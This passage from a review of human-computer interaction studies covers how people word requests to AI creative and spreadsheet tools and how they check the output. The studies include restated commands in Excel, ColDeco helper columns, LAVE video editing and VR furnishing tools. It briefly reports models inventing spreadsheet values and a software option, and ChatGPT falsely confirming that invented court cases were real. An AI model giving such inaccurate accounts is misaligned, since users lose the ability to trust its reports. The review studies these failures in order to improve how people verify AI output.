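The guide changed how some people explained failures. One woman had assumed that more detail in the prompt meant more detail in the picture. When the tool later didn't follow her instruction to zoom in, she suggested that it had prioritised other words. This explanation is more useful than "my prompt was bad" because it gives her something specific to try, a shorter prompt. But nobody tested whether she was right, and a user who has just learned one reason for failure may apply it to every failure.

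Four participants resisted the guide because they feared it would limit their creativity. Experimenting on their own let them follow their intuition, and in art an unplanned result can be worth keeping. This preference is reasonable when users have no fixed goal, but less so when they want a particular picture and keep failing to get it.

Most artists and hobbyists in a separate survey preferred to learn from tutorials. Of the 159 people Liu and colleagues surveyed, 52.8% preferred third-party tutorials, such as YouTube videos, and 13.2% preferred the toolmakers' own. Another 29.6% preferred to experiment. The most common reason for avoiding tutorials was confusing terminology.

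### Three causes of a failed instruction

Suppose someone asks a video tool to make a film's ending "feel warmer" and gets the same ending with an orange tint. At least three things could have gone wrong. The user may have wanted gentler music, which the tool cannot add. The tool may be able to change the music but have applied "warmer" to the colour instead. Or the user may not yet know what a warmer ending would involve.

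| Cause | Useful repair | Likely waste of time |
|---|---|---|
| The tool can't change the music | Change it in another program | Rewording the request |
| The tool misread "warmer" | Ask for gentler music | Switching programs |
| The user hasn't decided what "warmer" means | Compare several different endings | Adding arbitrary detail to the prompt |

The user sees an orange ending whatever the cause. Older software made a missing feature easier to recognise, because it usually had no button. A text box accepts any request, even one for an animation the tool has no command for, and the model usually returns something that looks like an attempt. One participant in the PowerPoint study said prompting was not difficult because the assistant accepted anything he typed.

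Another participant in that study asked for a zigzag animation, and ChatGPT told them to choose a "zigzag" option that they could not find in their copy of PowerPoint. Khurana and colleagues classify the option as a hallucination. The participant wondered why it was up to them to find it. Six participants instead thought such problems arose because the instructions were for another version of the software. Another person could not tell whether the prompt, the computer or the answer was at fault: "I was not sure which one of them was making mistake."

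The causes can also occur together. A user with a vague aim will usually write a vague prompt, and seeing what the tool can do may change what the user wants. Separating them still helps because most people seem to start with the same repair. *Understanding Student Perceptions, Mistakes, and Debugging Approaches (2026)* studied how students revised prompts after a model wrote faulty code. Among the 174 students whose strategies the researchers classified, the most common approach was to clarify the request or add detail, and only a few mentioned breaking the problem into smaller parts. These students had a picture of the problem and failing test cases to work from, which most users of creative tools lack.

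Adding detail to a prompt makes sense if the wording is at fault, but if the tool can't do the job, more detail only leads to more failures. *MonitrLLM (2026)* collected people's own reports of how their conversations with models turned out. Conversations with follow-up prompts failed 30% of the time, compared with 12% for those with a single prompt. Failed conversations had a median of four user messages, and successful ones had two. This doesn't show that follow-ups do harm, because harder tasks probably need more messages and also fail more often. But a long exchange is a reason to suspect that something other than the wording is wrong.

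A quick test is to ask for the smallest part of the result in the plainest terms. If the video tool can't replace the music in a ten-second clip, another description of warmth is unlikely to help, but if it can, the earlier wording was probably the problem. A user who doesn't know what small part to ask for may not have decided what they want.

That last difficulty is central to the "gulf of envisioning", the more recent addition to Norman's two gulfs. *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* by Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues (2023) introduces it as the distance between a person's initial intentions and a prompt that anticipates how the model can produce a good result. Their example is the request "Write a toast for Taylor". The user may want a heartwarming five-minute speech for a best friend's retirement party, with a humorous twist and a mention of golf, but someone who has not planned the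 speech may not know this yet.

Subramonyam and colleagues divide the gulf into three gaps. In the capability gap, the user can't work out how to turn a goal into a task for the model. To ask for a one-page summary of a two-page text, for instance, they have to decide what to keep. In the instruction gap, the user knows what to ask for but can't find words that produce it. In the intentionality gap, the user has skipped the planning and so has no clear idea of their own to compare the output with.

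These gaps only partly match the three causes of failure. The capability gap is mainly the user's difficulty in planning the task, not a missing feature in the tool. The instruction gap matches the problem of wording. The intentionality gap explains why errors are harder to notice and fix when users haven't settled on an aim, because a user without a speech in mind can't easily say what is wrong with the one they got.

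The paper supports its theory with cognitive research and an analysis of existing tools, not a user experiment. One of its more practical suggestions is that the interface ask for missing information, such as the intended audience. This would help someone who knows the answer but forgot to include it. Someone who is still undecided may learn more from seeing alternatives, although Subramonyam and colleagues warn that people can fixate on the first output they see.

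### Will better models make prompting skill unnecessary?

The people in these studies mostly used models that are now old, and newer ones need less careful wording. In *Educating future engineers about LLMs (2026)*, students wrote prompts for a navigation task that penalized mistakes such as collisions. Their prompts produced penalty-free results 18.7% of the time with an ordinary model and 55.7% of the time with a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering. The ordinary model needed step-by-step guidance, while the reasoning model could do well with a concise description of the task.

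This is good evidence that some prompting techniques are becoming less useful. But more than 40% of the attempts with the reasoning model incurred a penalty on a task with a clear goal.

A larger experiment separates the benefit of a better model from the benefit of better prompts. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2024), Jahani, Manning and colleagues had 1,893 people try to reproduce a picture with an image generator, using at least ten prompts each. They randomly assigned some participants to OpenAI's DALL-E 2 and others to its newer DALL-E 3, without telling them which model they had. They then ran the DALL-E 2 users' prompts through DALL-E 3.

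People using DALL-E 3 produced images closer to the target than people using DALL-E 2 did, a modest advantage of about 0.19 standard deviations in similarity. About half of this came from the model itself, since prompts written for DALL-E 2 gave better pictures when run on DALL-E 3. The other half came from how people wrote their prompts. Those using DALL-E 3 wrote prompts that were 24% longer on average and built more on their earlier attempts, but these prompts did not significantly improve the pictures when run on DALL-E 2.

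Participants in the experiment adapted without training. Trial and error worked because the target stayed on the screen and they could compare each picture they produced with it. The PowerPoint users also relied on trial and error, but they didn't know the right terms and often couldn't tell whether the instructions they got were correct. The quality of the feedback may therefore matter more than whether people experiment methodically.

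Jahani and colleagues also offer a simple mathematical model of why skill might matter less over time. In the model, the quality of the result is Q = 1 − e^(−θsx), where θ is the AI model's capacity, s is the user's skill and x is the effort they put into prompting. If each unit of effort carries a penalty k, a user who weighs quality against effort ends up with a quality of 1 − k/(θs).

Suppose k is 0.1 and two users have skills of 0.4 and 0.8. With a model of capacity 0.5, they reach qualities of 0.5 and 0.75. With a model of capacity 1, they reach 0.75 and 0.875, so the gap between them halves. The experimental results point in the same direction, as people who performed worse gained more from DALL-E 3.

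The paper also states that users put in more effort as models improve, but in its formula the best amount of effort rises only until θs reaches about 2.7 times k, and then falls. In the example, the better model leaves the less skilled user's effort unchanged and reduces the more skilled user's by a quarter. Longer prompts for DALL-E 3 therefore don't imply that people will need even longer ones for 2026 models.

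Software could also improve the prompt. A third group in the experiment used DALL-E 3 while GPT-4 silently rewrote their prompts, which reduced the newer model's advantage by 58%. The task was to copy a picture faithfully, but GPT-4 often added details or changed the meaning. A current model would probably rewrite prompts better, but it would still have to guess at anything the user had left out. Hidden rewriting also makes it harder to find the cause of a failure, because the user is judging a prompt that the image generator never received.

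*How to Ask the AI*, by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), argues that writing prompts is still a critical skill and recommends strategies for different tasks. But it uses language models to judge those strategies, so it can't show how much the strategies help ordinary users.

Better wording doesn't solve the problem of not knowing what a tool can do. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025) observed 31 people using Operator and Manus, two commercial agents that can browse the web and control a computer. Most participants used chatbots often but had never used an agent. They planned holidays, made slides and worked out how to spend $2,000 on their own development. They generally succeeded because the researchers had chosen simple tasks, but the agents' abilities often did not match participants' expectations.

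Those agents are also dated. Models could in principle remove much of the guesswork by recognising requests they can't carry out, but progress is uneven. Only Claude Opus 5.5 did well at this in ReWorldBench, a test of scene editing.

A model's impressive abilities can even make its limits harder to guess. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, point out that people who see a model write poems and answer intricate questions understandably assume that it can do simple arithmetic. When the researchers taught people a model's patterns of failure, people got better at anticipating where it was likely to be wrong, but the teaching did not show the same benefit for how accurate people and the model were together.

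## Spreadsheet calculations requested in plain language

Spreadsheet users who ask a language model for a calculation have the same wording problem as the PowerPoint users, but they have no fixed list of commands to learn because the model writes new code for each request. Liu, Sarkar and colleagues (2023) call this problem abstraction matching in *What It Wants Me To Say*. The user already knows what they want but has to word it at a level of detail the system can act on.

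A colleague looking at a table of astronauts would understand "Calculate average mission length", but the code has to specify which column holds the hours in space and how to count several missions that share one cell. The model has to guess these details if the request omits them, but a user who spells out every operation may as well write the formula themselves.

### Turning the code back into a command

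Liu and colleagues built an add-in for Excel. The user types a request in a side panel, and the add-in sends it with the table to Codex, an OpenAI model that wrote code. Codex returns a short Python program, which the add-in runs without showing it to the user. The add-in puts the result in the sheet as a new column, or in the panel if it is a single number or a new table.

The add-in then translates the program back into short English steps, which the user can edit and send as a new request. The translation uses fixed rules rather than a language model, so the steps come directly from the code that ran. They also show the user how to word a request so that the system can act on it.

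In the paper's worked example, the request for average mission length produces a step that reads "column Space Flight (hr) divided by count 'STS' from column Missions". Codex's calculation works only if every mission name contains "STS", the prefix for space shuttle flights. Buzz Aldrin flew on Gemini 12 and Apollo 11, so his count is zero and his cell stays empty. The user can see from the empty cells that something is wrong, find the cause by reading the step, and replace the count of "STS" with the number of commas plus one.

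Joseph Acaba's row has no such warning. He spent 3,307 hours in space on two missions, but only one was a shuttle flight, so the code divides by one and gives an average of 3,307 hours instead of 1,653.5. A user who looked only for gaps would miss this error, but the same step reveals both.

The steps serve as both an explanation and a command, so their wording is a compromise. "String" is a precise term for Codex but means little to most spreadsheet users, so the add-in says "text". Python counts from zero, so the add-in adds one to list positions before showing them and subtracts one before sending them back.

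The steps worked better as an explanation than as a command. When the researchers sent the tool's own steps back to Codex unedited, the output matched the original about 85% of the time, both for 126 queries based on questions from the help forum Stack Overflow and for 191 queries from their own study.

### A wrong answer that looks right

One of the study's tasks used a table of 24 Super Bowls, the championship games of American football. Participants had to find how many New Orleans had won. One typed "how many super bowls has New Orleans won", and Codex wrote code that counted the games with New Orleans in the "Host City" column. The code gives 3, the number of games the city hosted, but the correct answer is 1 because its team, the Saints, won only one.

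Nothing about the number 3 suggests a mistake. For another participant's similar request, the restated command had three steps: select the rows where the Host City column is New Orleans, select the Winner column, and count. That participant changed the first step so that it selected the rows where the Winner column is New Orleans Saints, and removed the second step.

Rewording the original request might not have worked. A third participant asked how many times New Orleans appeared "in the winners column", and Codex still used the Host City column. The participant saw that column's name in the steps and realized that the tool had misread the request, which is hard to work out from a wrong number alone.

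Restated steps might also have revealed why two of the film charts in Lee and colleagues' study showed opposite trends.

### Did the restated commands help?

Liu and colleagues tested the design with 24 people. Half used restated commands. The other half used an otherwise identical add-in that gave general advice on prompting instead. The advice was to describe the task in steps, specify the expected kind of output and confirm that the request didn't rely on outside knowledge.

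The study therefore compared two kinds of help. The researchers had already tried a version without guidance in an informal pilot, where five spreadsheet users reworded a failed request only about twice before giving up.

Besides the Super Bowl question, participants calculated average mission lengths and identified houses that met three conditions. They had up to 15 minutes for each task.

| | Restated commands | General advice |
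|---|---|---|
| Average time for all three tasks | 32 min 38 s | 27 min 51 s |
| Average queries to first solution, Super Bowls | 3.17 | 2.33 |
| Average queries to first solution, astronauts | 3.50 | 3.33 |
| Average queries to first solution, houses | 4.50 | 2.42 |

Everyone completed every task. The groups did not differ significantly in time, number of queries, or answers to questionnaires about workload and usability. But 12 people per group are too few to rule out a real disadvantage to restating commands. In the house task, the restated commands group needed about two more queries on average, and a simple t-test on the published figures gives p of about 0.06.

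Some of the extra queries were useful. Codex often checked only one or two of the three conditions for a house, or put each condition in its own column without combining them. The steps helped people recognise a partial answer and build on it. In this task, the group with restated commands moved on to a next step 11 times, and the other group did so twice.

The test was also too easy to show how well either group would catch errors in ordinary work. The tables had about 25 rows, so participants could check results by eye. Several expected the steps to be more useful in large tables, where checking every row is impractical, but the study didn't test this. The participants were also unusually well prepared, because 14 of the 24 were at least moderately experienced programmers and only three had little or no programming experience.

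### How requests failed and how people rewrote them

The researchers analysed 293 queries, using the hidden code to identify what had gone wrong. They found 12 types of failure, which fall into four groups.

| Group | Types of failure |
|---|---|
| Technical | No code; code that does not run |
| Input | Wrong column despite a clear request; wrong column after an unclear one |
| Output | Attempt to overwrite a column when the user asked for a new one; attempt to overwrite one when the request was unclear; extra columns; missing columns |
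| Logic | Partial answer; invented data; wrong method; other incorrect code |

Technical failures occurred in 55 queries (18.8%) and produced a generic error message, but many of the other failures produced something that could be mistaken for an answer.

The invented data are the clearest example of hallucination. One participant asked for a column with each astronaut's average flight hours per mission. Codex listed 23 numbers, one for each astronaut, instead of writing a calculation. Ten are wrong when checked against the participant's table. Aldrin's average, for instance, appears as 289 hours, which is his total for two missions.

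Invented numbers look just like calculated ones in a column. More than half the values here were correct, so someone who checked a few rows could easily have found nothing wrong. Liu and colleagues count such lists as failures even when every value is right, because the code would not work on other data.

The researchers also identified 16 ways in which people rewrote their requests:

| Group | Rewriting strategies |
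|---|---|
| Scope | Add steps; ask for less |
| Detail | Explain how to calculate something; describe the result more fully; name the input columns; specify the type of output; name the output columns |
| Language | Break the request into steps; reuse the tool's steps; imitate the tool's wording; use code-like symbols |
| Aim | Ask for something different; start over; move to the next step; test what the tool can do |
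| Other | Any other rewording |

People who saw the tool restate their commands as steps reused those steps 25 times. People who didn't see them more often broke the request down themselves (13 times, compared with once) and used code-like symbols (39 times, compared with 23). They also started over more often in the astronaut and house tasks (ten times, compared with three). Liu and colleagues suggest that the steps helped people see when a faulty result was worth keeping and correcting.

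This is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than the paper's statistics suggest. The two researchers who classified the rewrites agreed only 57.3% of the time before they discussed their differences. The paper also reports a very large difference between the groups' strategies (χ² = 70.3), but this appears to have been calculated using the second group's counts as exact expected values. An ordinary comparison of the two groups gives a χ² of about 29 (p of about 0.006). Even that result overstates the certainty, because the test assumes that the rewrites are independent, when every participant contributed several.

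Most of the evidence that people understood the tool better and felt more in control of it comes from interviews. Seven of the 12 people who saw restated commands picked up vocabulary or phrasing from the steps. One with little programming experience said the steps showed "what it wants me to say". Another said that with more use "you get less worried".

Feeling less worried is an improvement only if the results are accurate enough to justify it. The researchers did not deliberately include errors that the steps made look reasonable, so they could not tell whether people's confidence matched the tool's accuracy. Their evidence shows that restated commands can help people repair an error they have noticed, but it doesn't establish that people notice more errors.

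The study also used a Codex model that OpenAI has since withdrawn. A current model would probably choose the winner column and calculate the averages properly, so the failure rates are a poor guide to today's tools. But the problem of unstated choices remains, and Liu and colleagues expected people to use better models for more complicated and risky work.

### Inspecting a calculation in parts

A restated command can match the user's request exactly and still give the wrong result if the data contain a case the user did not think of. *COLDECO* (Ferdowsi, Williams and colleagues, 2023) describes another Excel add-in, built to help people find such cases.

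In their example, a user asks for a column of people's initials, made from their first, middle and last names. The description of the calculation and the first few results look sensible. But two of the 11 people in the table have no middle name, and the code leaves their initials blank.

ColDeco exposes this error in two ways. Its summary rows show one example from each group of rows that the code handles alike, so the user sees one row with initials and one without. Its helper columns show intermediate results. One joins the first and middle initials, and another contains the last initial. For someone without a middle name, the column of joined initials is already blank, which shows where the calculation fails.

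Ferdowsi and colleagues tested the helper columns with 24 people, at least 18 of them moderately experienced programmers. Each person judged four results generated by Codex, two with helper columns and two without, and had up to seven minutes for each. All four came with descriptions and summary rows. Two of the results were correct, and the other two were wrong in a small number of rows.

In one of the faulty results, the code labelled TV shows by popularity, ratings and number of votes. Six of the 12 people with helper columns judged this result incorrectly, compared with three of the 12 without them. The difference was not statistically significant, but there was no sign that the columns helped. People with helper columns were significantly less confident in their answers. The fault was in the last of a chain of conditions, so they had to expand the calculation four times to reach it.

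Participants rated helper columns about 4.5 out of 5 for showing intermediate values, and one called the feature a "show-your-work button". Opinions of the summary rows improved with practice, but some people did not understand how the tool had grouped the rows and preferred to search the table themselves.

Ferdowsi and colleagues attribute the poor results on the harder tasks to time pressure and tentatively conclude that people could diagnose the code correctly without that pressure. That may be true, but they did not test anyone without a time limit. They also had no group without inspection tools, so the study can't show whether ColDeco as a whole improved people's judgements. The high ratings don't show this either, since people rated helper columns highly without performing better with them.

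### Co-audit

Gordon and colleagues use the term "co-audit" for any tool that helps a person double-check generated content, and their two main examples are restated commands and ColDeco. Such a tool need not use AI or prove that the output is correct. Co-audit helps the user after the model responds, whereas prompting advice helps beforehand. Restated commands help at both stages, because the user can check the steps and then edit them into a better request.

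How much checking makes sense depends on how hard the errors are to see and how much damage they could do. A faulty formula may not matter in a rough exploration but could be disastrous in a major business decision. Gordon and colleagues suggest that frequent checks should be as quick as a spelling checker, while a check at the end of a project can require more effort from the user.

They warn against relying on a model to check itself. In their example, a lawyer asked ChatGPT whether court cases it had cited were real. ChatGPT had invented them but answered yes, and a judge later fined the lawyer. The English steps and helper columns avoid this problem because ordinary software derives them from the code.

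A checking tool can also lead people to rely too much on the AI's output. A clear list of steps may reassure someone who hasn't thought about whether the steps are right, and people may skip a check that takes a lot of work. Gordon and colleagues based their advice on an internal Microsoft workshop and had not tested these risks.

### Business users and explained analyses

For *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) recruited ten people closer to the typical end user. The participants worked in marketing, sales or business development and had no professional experience in programming or data science. Each assessed eight AI analyses of a hypothetical TV company's sales data.

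The model, Llama 3.1, wrote the code and a plain-language explanation of its methods and results. Participants saw only the explanation, which the researchers had corrected where necessary to match the code. They had good reason to be careful, since each task came with a warning that the AI often made mistakes, and the three best performers earned a $6 bonus on top of the basic $8. They also had to describe the AI's method in their own words before listing any problems.

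All ten professionals still missed serious flaws that could have led to bad decisions, and no flaw was caught consistently. Most did not object when the AI explained sudden peaks in sales without considering holidays. When it looked for ways to maximise sales, it considered only values within the historical range, so it never tried spending more on advertising than the company had spent before. Nobody noticed this, although spotting it requires no statistics.

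Participants were better at finding faults in the explanation's content than at noticing what was missing from it. Restated commands probably have the same weakness, because they list only the operations in the code, so the user still has to think of any that are missing.

In a second survey, Virk and Liu showed 18 new participants explanations that broke the method into clear steps. Half of each person's explanations also listed two alternatives to every step. The two kinds of explanation differed most clearly on a question about the best price between $800 and $1,200, for which the AI had tested only one price.

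| Presentation | People who noticed that the AI had tested only one price |
|---|---|
| Paragraphs (first survey) | 5 of 10 |
| Separate steps | 8 of 9 |
| Separate steps with alternatives | 4 of 9 |

This was the only flaw that people were substantially more likely to notice when they saw only the separate steps. Even for this flaw, the gap between the two versions in the second survey could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.13, Fisher's exact test). The comparison with the first survey is even less reliable because the researchers generated new analyses for the second survey.

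The alternatives had mixed effects. In four tasks, people who saw them found the most flaws, even though the alternatives did not point to those flaws. In three others, people found more with the steps alone. The alternatives may have encouraged some people to think critically and overwhelmed others with technical choices. Virk and Liu treat their results as early evidence because the groups were small.

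Every analysis contained at least one flaw, so the surveys can't show how often participants would reject a sound one. Some did make mistaken objections. One thought the AI should use more of the data for testing its predictions than for training, the reverse of normal practice.

Several participants wanted charts or concrete data. A chief marketing officer complained that without them "we're just supposed to trust the results". Charts might make some errors easier to see, such as a wildly inaccurate sales forecast, but they can also hide errors, as the film charts did.

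### Steps that users can edit in advance

People who struggle to find errors in a finished analysis might do better if they could correct the steps before the tool carries them out. Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, using a planning feature for an AI agent in Excel. The agent, which used Claude Sonnet 4.5, asked clarifying questions and then proposed a plan of up to seven short steps. Users could edit, reorder or delete steps, or run only the first few and inspect the result.

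The researchers recruited 24 people who used spreadsheets regularly, and excluded beginners. Each completed one task with the planning feature and a similar one without it. Half created a budget and a schedule, and the others used large tables to plan a holiday and choose a film.

| | With planning | Without planning |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per task | 10.4 min | 8.8 min |
| Requirements stated after seeing edits to the spreadsheet | 14% | 41% |
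| Participants very satisfied with the spreadsheet | 22 of 24 | 23 of 24 |

Participants answered 88 of the agent's 99 questions, so the planning feature led them to give information earlier than they otherwise would have. But only 10 of the 24 participants changed the first proposed plan, and two edited it directly. The finished spreadsheets had similar contents with and without planning.

Most participants nevertheless preferred to plan, and 14 spoke positively about being able to edit the steps. Kumar and colleagues argue that this sense of control is valuable even when people don't use it. It may well make the tool more pleasant, but it could also make people who accept a plan without examining it feel that they have checked the work. The researchers also suggest that the agent's questions and plans may have strongly influenced what people asked for.

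The study could not test whether planning helps people catch errors, because the tasks had no single correct answer and the researchers planted no mistakes. The researchers work at Microsoft, which has since added the feature to Excel, and they acknowledge that this could have influenced their interpretation.

The preference for planning depended on the task and the person. People creating a budget or schedule liked it more than people analysing data did. Nine participants who gave detailed requirements at the start enjoyed working without it more. One person who preferred to work directly said it was easier to "change your mind on the fly".

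Kumar and colleagues compare their results with those in *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (Kazemitabaar, Williams and colleagues, 2024). In that study too, people felt more in control when they could steer the AI's work, but measures of task performance did not improve. Both studies support editable steps as a way to make people feel involved, but neither gives good reason to expect more accurate results from the steps alone.

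Users can also ask for output that is easier to check. *Steering Semantic Data Processing With DocWrangler* (2025) describes ten people who used language models to analyse collections of documents. Some began with deliberately vague requests to learn what the documents contained. Users also turned open-ended requests into classification tasks because the output was easier to verify. For example, someone analysing course reviews might ask the model to label each complaint as being about pace, marking or workload. A wrong label is easier to spot than a subtle error in a long summary, although fixed labels can hide complaints the user did not anticipate.

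## Storyboards, scripts and draft images in video and 3D tools

A spreadsheet user can find a wrong column name by reading a list of steps, but such a list is less useful for a film or a furnished room, because an instruction like "put a sofa by the window" fits many results. Researchers have therefore tried intermediate representations that are partly visual, or that tie words to particular clips, moments and objects.

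### Footage described in words

*LAVE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2024) presents a video editor that first turns the user's footage into text. An image-captioning model describes one frame from each second of video. GPT-4 then uses the captions to write a title and summary for every clip, which the user can read without playing it. GPT-4 doesn't receive the frames, so it relies only on this text when it searches, orders or trims the clips.

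Suppose the user asks for a video of a trip to France that starts with the city and moves on to food. LAVE restates the goal and lists the actions it proposes, such as finding clips and then making a storyboard. The user can request changes or press Enter to approve the first action. After seeing its result, they can approve, alter or cancel the next one.

In LAVE, GPT-4 makes a storyboard by choosing an order for the clips and describing the story scene by scene. LAVE rearranges the timeline when it shows this description, so the user is checking an edit that has already happened rather than a true preview, although they can undo it.

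Wang and colleagues tested LAVE with eight people from a technology company, half of them beginners at video editing. Each brought at least 20 clips of their own and had 20 to 30 minutes to make a video. Seven people rated their satisfaction with the result 6 out of 7, and one rated it 5. They generally found the automation trustworthy and felt highly in control.

The study did not compare LAVE with a version that lacked the plan or the descriptions, and it did not count errors. Wang and colleagues saw LAVE trim clips inaccurately on a "non-negligible number of occasions", often when a request involved something the captions didn't cover, such as brightness or motion. Participants noticed at least some of these errors. Three preferred to trim by hand because LAVE's choices did not fully match what they wanted. The study can't show how many bad trims stayed in the finished videos.

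For each trim, LAVE shows a written reason and a row of frames, with the removed frames dimmed. LAVE bases the reason on the same captions it used to choose the trim, so the reason can't reveal what the captions left out. The frames come from the footage itself, so if someone asks for the brightest moment and LAVE picks a dark one, they can see the mistake even if the reason sounds sensible.

A beginner called the storyboards' reasoning "pretty good", while a participant who had studied film found some of it "grammatically correct but somewhat nonsensical artistically". The beginner may have been easier to convince, or may have received a better storyboard, since the two were editing different footage.

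One participant also drew on the descriptions to word his commands, reusing words from the clip titles because he assumed that LAVE would understand them better. Spreadsheet users similarly borrowed phrases from restated commands.

### Commands inside a script

A storyboard sets the order of scenes but not the exact timing of events within them. Timing matters in data videos, which explain charts with narration and animation. *Data Playwright* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2024) lets users write animation commands directly into the narration.

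In one example, an analyst writes a script about a chart of iris flowers. Just before the word "displaying", she adds a command in curly brackets to fade out all the lines. The lines disappear when the computer-generated voice reaches that word. If she puts square brackets around a phrase, the animation lasts as long as the phrase takes to say.

Text-to-speech software timestamps each word, and fixed rules use those timestamps to place the animations. GPT-4 is used for a less certain step, working out which effect and which parts of the chart a command refers to. For example, it turns "hide the blue lines" into a search for elements with that colour and shape. If the command doesn't specify an effect, the program may choose a default.

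Ten people with basic knowledge of charts each made two videos. They wrote 126 commands, and 82 of them (65%) came with square brackets, which suggests that people wanted precise control over timing. On five-point scales, they rated the system an average of 4.2 for satisfaction and 4.4 for ease of use. The study did not compare the system with another way of making the videos.

Participants changed 35 of the commands. They changed 23 after seeing a preview and wanting something different, such as "fly in" instead of "fade in", and 12 because the system had misunderstood them. The 12 corrections show that people caught some errors, but not what share they caught, because the paper doesn't report how many misunderstandings people missed or accepted.

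Shen and colleagues give four reasons for the failures:

| Command | Why it failed |
|---|---|
| "back to normal" | The system could not return to an earlier moment |
| "shake the bar" | Its library had no such effect |
| "magically show elements" | The description was vague, so the system used a default animation |
| "fade in the yellow radar" | The system did not treat the yellow shape's border as part of the shape |

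The requests to shake a bar and go back to normal asked for things the tool could not do, so wording them more clearly would not have helped. A more specific verb might have made the "magical" request work.

The yellow shape is a different problem. The command matches what an ordinary viewer would see, although Shen and colleagues describe it as contradicting the "visual facts". It conflicted with the file, which stored the picture as a shape with an additional border. The user could not have discovered this from the script beforehand, but the preview could show that the border had not faded in with the rest.

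### Pointing instead of describing

Two Data Playwright participants wanted to select parts of the chart by clicking or sketching on them. *Integrating Large Language Models into Text Animation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an editor for animated text with a similar option. Users can drag a clip, effect or file into the chat, or type a symbol (as with "@" in messaging apps) and choose an item from a list.

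The editor can also prompt the user to clarify a request. If someone asks to enlarge "the title" in a project with three titles, it can show a menu of the three. When details are missing, it can show a form with fields such as font and colour, or a button for uploading a file. The editor sends the answer to the model, GPT-4o, which then proposes an action for the user to adjust, approve or reject.

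Eleven people with one to eight years of video experience tried the editor. They animated a supplied text with and without the AI assistant, then made a project of their own. The paper reports a usability score of 75 out of 100 and interview comments, but no separate results for work done without the assistant. The researchers didn't test the menus separately or count errors, so their claim that the menus make the assistant more accurate is untested.

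The claim is still plausible when it is unclear which object the user means, because choosing from a menu settles that. It is less convincing for other errors, since choosing the right title doesn't specify what "livelier" should look like. The menu also appears only if the model detects that a command is ambiguous, so a confident wrong guess goes straight into the proposed action. The 3D previews that Chen, Gomaa and colleagues tested had the same weakness.

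### Draft pictures of 3D objects

Generating a detailed 3D object can take too long for quick experiments. *Dreamcrafter* (Vachha, Kang and colleagues, 2025) reduces the wait by showing flat pictures first. In virtual reality, the user points at the ground and names an object, and about 15 seconds later the program offers three pictures of it. The chosen picture stands in the scene, labeled with the prompt, until the program produces the 3D version. Users can also build a rough shape from spheres, cubes and cylinders, and an image model turns it into a more detailed picture.

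Seven people used Dreamcrafter to decorate a space for a winter party. They made 37 new objects by prompting alone and 10 by building shapes first, although three of them said building gave them more control. Feeling more in control may therefore not be enough to make people choose the slower method. The counts don't show that people cared little about control, though, because many found prompting easier and the building tool was awkward to use.

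Six participants relied mainly on the pictures to judge the overall composition. But participants' median confidence about how the final scene would look was only 3 out of 5. Every participant had the pictures, and the study did not measure the errors they caught or how closely the finished objects matched the pictures.

*HANDMADE* (Huang, Shamir and colleagues, 2026) gives users more influence over the draft. The user sketches an object in mid-air, using a different colour for each part, and then names and describes the parts. HandMade renders the sketch from the front, left, back and right. The image generator ChatGPT Images 2.0 uses these views and the descriptions to make several sets of cleaner pictures. The user can request changes and combine pictures from different sets before another model builds the 3D object.

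That last model receives no text, so the written descriptions can affect the object only through the pictures. If a basket is missing from all four pictures, it will probably be missing from the object too. This makes the pictures a better place to look for errors than a written explanation that isn't used to produce the result.

In the main study, 18 people, most with little 3D experience, looked at a school chair with a writing tablet and a basket under the seat. They then drew it from memory twice, once in 3D in virtual reality and once in 2D on an iPad. Both versions included the four-view pictures. Participants rated the pictures' usefulness for deciding whether and how to revise at 4.61 out of 5 with 3D drawing and 4.44 with 2D drawing.

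People made 53 revisions across the 36 sessions, including generating new pictures 14 times and rebuilding the object 19 times. All 12 changes they requested by chat concerned shape, the relationship between parts or consistency between views. In five sessions, people combined corrected pictures with ones they had left unchanged. Compared with the ratings, these revisions are stronger evidence that people used the pictures to check and repair their work, but some may have corrected the user's own drawing or reflected a change of mind.

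Written instructions were not always enough to fix a mistake. One participant returned to virtual reality to remove a small piece of the chair's frame because the piece was hard to identify in writing. Huang and colleagues suggest letting users select the exact region an instruction applies to.

Huang and colleagues compared the objects with the original chair by measuring the average distance between surfaces. Objects made from 3D drawings were 8.3% closer to the chair on average, and closer for 15 of the 18 people. This supports drawing in 3D, but it can't show whether the pictures helped, because both versions had them. The measure also doesn't establish that every part is present or properly connected.

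Extra pictures can also improve the result by giving the 3D-generation model more information, even if the user never inspects them. In a separate technical test of 20 designs, an average of 79% of the points in the user's sketch lay close to the finished object's surface when the model worked from several pictures, compared with 72% when it worked from one. The figure was 65% when the image generator received the description without the sketch.

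### Floor plans for a virtual room

To find out what an intermediate step adds for users, researchers need to compare a tool with and without it. *VRCopilot* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) made this comparison with a tool for furnishing virtual rooms.

In its automatic mode, the user asks for a complete room and the AI fills it with furniture. In the "scaffolded" mode, the room starts as wireframes, which are flat outlines on the floor. The user can draw these outlines while saying what each one stands for, or start from outlines the AI suggests, and then turn them into furniture. In the manual mode, the user adds pieces one at a time, either from a catalogue or by pointing at a spot, asking for an item such as a chair, and choosing from three suggestions.

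In *Towards End-user Creation of Immersive Experiences*, participants felt significantly more in control with wireframes than with automatic creation, and more in control still in the manual mode. They felt most creative in the manual mode, with no significant difference between the other two. Perceived effort was about the same in all three.

This is good evidence that wireframes give people a greater sense of control than a fully automatic room does. But the manual mode, which had no wireframes, scored highest, so people's sense of control probably depended on how many decisions they made themselves. Wireframes let them choose the furniture's type and size, and the manual mode also let them choose its style.

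The comparison did not measure whether people noticed badly placed furniture. In an earlier VRCopilot study, a design expert looked for patterns in room layouts that fourteen people had created with and without AI. The layouts made with AI tended to have more varied functions and colours, but people paid more attention to spacing when they worked without it, including room to walk around and access to daylight. The users had either missed the weaker spacing in the AI layouts or accepted it. The expert did not compare rooms made with and without wireframes, so it's unknown whether a floor plan would have helped.

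### Feeling in control and catching errors

| Tool | What the user can inspect | Tested without it? | Main measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAVE | Clip descriptions, plan and storyboard | No | Satisfaction, ease, trust and control |
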